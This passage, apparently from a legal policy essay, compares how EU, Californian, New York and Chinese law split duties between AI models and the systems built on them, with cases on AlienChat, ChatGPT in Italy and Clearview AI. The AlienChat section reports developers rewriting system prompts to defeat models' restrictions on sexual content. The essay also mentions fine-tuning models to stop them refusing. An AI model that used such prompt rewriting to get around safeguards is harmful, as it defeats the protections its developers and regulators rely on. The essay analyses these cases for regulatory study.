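The European Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee how a very large modification will change a model's risks, so someone else should take over the assessment. This implies that the original developer remains responsible for assessing smaller changes. The Commission's Code fits this view, since it requires developers to test their models with fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools, and to make their safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks. Developers should therefore find out first whether a small change can make their model dangerous.

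It is reasonable to expect a developer to anticipate a change that many people would think of, such as fine-tuning a model to stop it refusing. This is less reasonable for specialised changes, because a developer can't be expected to guess what a chemicals company will put in its retrieval database. The developer then has a duty to assess the model without knowing about the change, and the company that made the change has no such duty.

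The rules for systems can cover part of this gap. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Neither condition depends on training. Of the two clinics that use the same model, the one that wrote instructions about chest pain becomes the provider of a high-risk system if those instructions turn a general chatbot into a tool for emergency triage, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The clinic that trained an adapter to shorten replies probably, and rightly, gains no new duties.

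Article 25 of the EU AI Act doesn't help when the new purpose isn't on the list of high-risk uses or when nobody would declare it. Someone who gives hacking tools to a model in order to attack a company has built a dangerous system, but won't declare its purpose.

### Frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, succeeded the vetoed SB 1047. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of their assessments.

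SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based *system* that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Howard criticised this wording in SB 1047, but the legislature kept it in SB 53. A court would probably still reject the argument that the definition excludes bare weights, because the rest of the law is plainly about trained models and the companies that train them.

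New York's RAISE Act avoids this difficulty. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a model as an information system "or component of an information system" that produces outputs from inputs, so it covered weights whether they count as a system or only as part of one. The bill also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model's outputs, if the training cost more than $5 million. This addition was sensible because a threshold based on computation can miss a capable model made cheaply by copying an expensive one. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

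Both states' laws make the developer responsible and don't apply to most deployed systems. They set fewer requirements than the EU does for how to test a model, so a developer in California can choose its own scaffolding and tools as long as it publishes its approach. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models.

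The federal government has opposed state laws of this kind. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding these two would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### China's rules for services

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in China. They don't cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public. Companies are responsible for the content their services produce, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration.

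The regulator has continued to write rules for particular kinds of service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes those for chatbots that act as friends or partners. Such rules can address dangers specific to companionship, whatever model the chatbot uses.

China's 2023 rules for AI services also cover the models behind those services. They require providers to use lawfully sourced training data and foundation models, so the company running a service has to make sure that its model is acceptable. An app that connects to an already registered model can usually go through a simpler registration of its own. In the EU, by contrast, a model's developer has to think about systems that other companies might build.

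### AlienChat

A criminal case about the boundary between a model and a system ended on December 3, 2026. It concerned AlienChat, a Chinese companion app. Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that the developers connected the app to foreign language models without the security assessment or registration that China requires. They also rewrote the system prompts to get around the models' restrictions on sexual content.

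The Yangtse Evening Post's report on the appeal, *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), gives the trial court's findings. The app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid, and took in more than 3.63 million yuan (about $500,000). Police sampled 12,495 conversation segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene segments came from 141 of the 150 users, so sexual conversation was a normal use of the paid service.

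In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced one of the two developers to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for *making* obscene material for profit. Beijing News journalist Liu Siwei reports in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026) that one of the court's main reasons was that the system prompts had enabled the model to keep producing such content. The appeal court upheld the sentences but changed the offence to making *and disseminating* obscene material.

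The authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. The police referred the case as one of making obscene material, but the prosecutors charged the developers with disseminating it. Which offence fits depends partly on who produced the text. If the developers only passed on what a model and its users had written, "disseminating" fits better. A court can say the developers made the material only if it treats the system prompt as a large enough contribution to the output.

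The case therefore concerned the app, and above all its prompts. Sun and colleagues cite the first judgment as placing the fault with the system's developers rather than the underlying model. An assessment of the model alone would have suggested no fault, because the model had restrictions that the developers had to defeat.

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained this reasoning more fully in a similar case. Legal Daily reports in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) that six people ran a paid service that produced more than 370,000 still images, and most of those the authorities sampled were obscene. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output. The judge added that a generative model usually comes with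 safety filters and isn't itself a criminal tool.

The judge also said the defendants had "trained" the model into such a tool, though rewriting a system prompt does not train a model. The error did not affect the decision, which rested on control. It would matter under a rule like the Commission's one-third test, which counts only computation used for training. Under that test, a prompt that defeats a model's restrictions, like the one that helped send two people to prison in Shanghai, is not a modification.

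### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against ChatGPT. The Garante objected to how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the service. OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy and brought it back about a month later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

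Sun and colleagues use the case to show a mismatch between complaint and remedy. The complaint was partly about the model's training, but the order restricted the service. When ChatGPT came back, any personal data that the weights had absorbed was still there, and a better privacy notice couldn't remove it.

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, lists the charges. One was that OpenAI hadn't shown a legal basis for training the models underlying ChatGPT. The others concerned the service or the company's conduct, and included an inadequate privacy notice, a lack of age checks and a failure to report a data breach. News coverage blurred the difference between the models and the system. For example, ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* says the data was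 used to train "ChatGPT", which is the system.

The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The court published its full reasoning in May. PPC Land explains that the court found Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, but did not clear the company of the charges. EU privacy law generally makes one national regulator responsible for a company that operates across the EU.

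The case never settled whether the training was lawful, but it shows why the distinction between model and system matters for remedies. A regulator can address a missing age check by ordering the company to change the service. If it finds that the training itself was unlawful, it has to decide whether to accept the existing weights, order the company to alter them, or ban every system that uses them.

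### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells a facial recognition service, mostly to the police. Its software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compares it with embeddings of faces in billions of photographs the company collected from the web. Sun and colleagues report that when regulators argued that this violated people's privacy, Clearview replied that the algorithm and the database were separate components, and that the algorithm was neutral.

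The first half of this reply is correct. The algorithm is a trained network, and the embeddings of people's faces are data that the network produced, so the database is outside the model. But the complaint was largely about the database, which is still part of the system and still Clearview's responsibility.

In May 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database, and to give state and local bodies in Illinois no access for five years. The settlement restricted access to one component, the database. Clearview could still sell the algorithm without the database and continue serving police elsewhere in the country.

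In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement in a separate class action against Clearview. The company had too little money to pay substantial damages, so the people whose faces it had collected received a claim on 23% of its value. The settlement didn't regulate the model or the system, and it gave the victims a financial interest in the company's success.

Clearview fared worse in the EU, Canada and Australia, where regulators found that it had broken privacy law. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the privacy laws, not to disagreement about what a model is. The case is therefore weak evidence that a better definition would have changed the outcome, though it is a good example of a company using the boundary as a defence.

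### Which level should the law regulate?

One argument for regulating models is that only a few companies train the most capable ones, and regulators know who they are. One assessment of a model can find a problem that would otherwise turn up in every product built on it. Only the developer has the training data, versions of the model without safeguards, and experts who know how it works. The European Commission adds in its guidelines that companies building on a model need to understand it before they can meet their own duties.

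Once a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall them, and the people who misuse them won't submit their systems for assessment. If the misuse involves weapons or large cyberattacks, an assessment of the finished system would come too late or not at all.

On the other hand, harm occurs in systems. An assessor who looks at a model can't know whether it will rank job applicants or recommend boots, and a mistake that is trivial in recommending boots is serious in ranking applicants. The company that runs a system can see its users and change its prompts, tools and filters within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context applies here, because the operator often has the missing context.

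There are far too many AI systems to assess one by one, and they change constantly. To narrow them down, the EU selects systems whose purposes could seriously affect people, and China selects services open to the public. The two US states mostly make no such selection.

The EU's rules for models and systems probably wouldn't have required anyone to test in advance whether a new system prompt could turn AlienChat's model into a sex chatbot. Companionship isn't on the list of high-risk purposes, so the rules for high-risk systems wouldn't have covered the app. The model's developer might have had to assess the model, but the European Commission's Code requires every signatory to examine only four risks: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Developers have to consider other risks, including illegal content, only if they are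 big enough to be systemic.

That may be acceptable, because sexual chat between adults is legal in much of Europe, and requiring an assessment of every app would be expensive and find few violations. If an app does break the law, a court can examine it afterwards, as the Shanghai court did. Waiting until then is reasonable when the harm is limited and someone identifiable can be held responsible.

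It is a bad policy for catastrophic or irreversible harms, which are the ones that require assessing the model before release. When a system has serious but more ordinary consequences, as hiring tools and emergency triage do, whoever gives it that purpose needs to assess the system itself. The EU's two tracks roughly follow this division, so the delay to the second is more serious than it looks. Until December 2027, a company that builds a hiring tool can receive documentation of the model's limits from its developer, as Article 53 requires, and have no duty under the Act to check whether those limits matter for the people it rejects.
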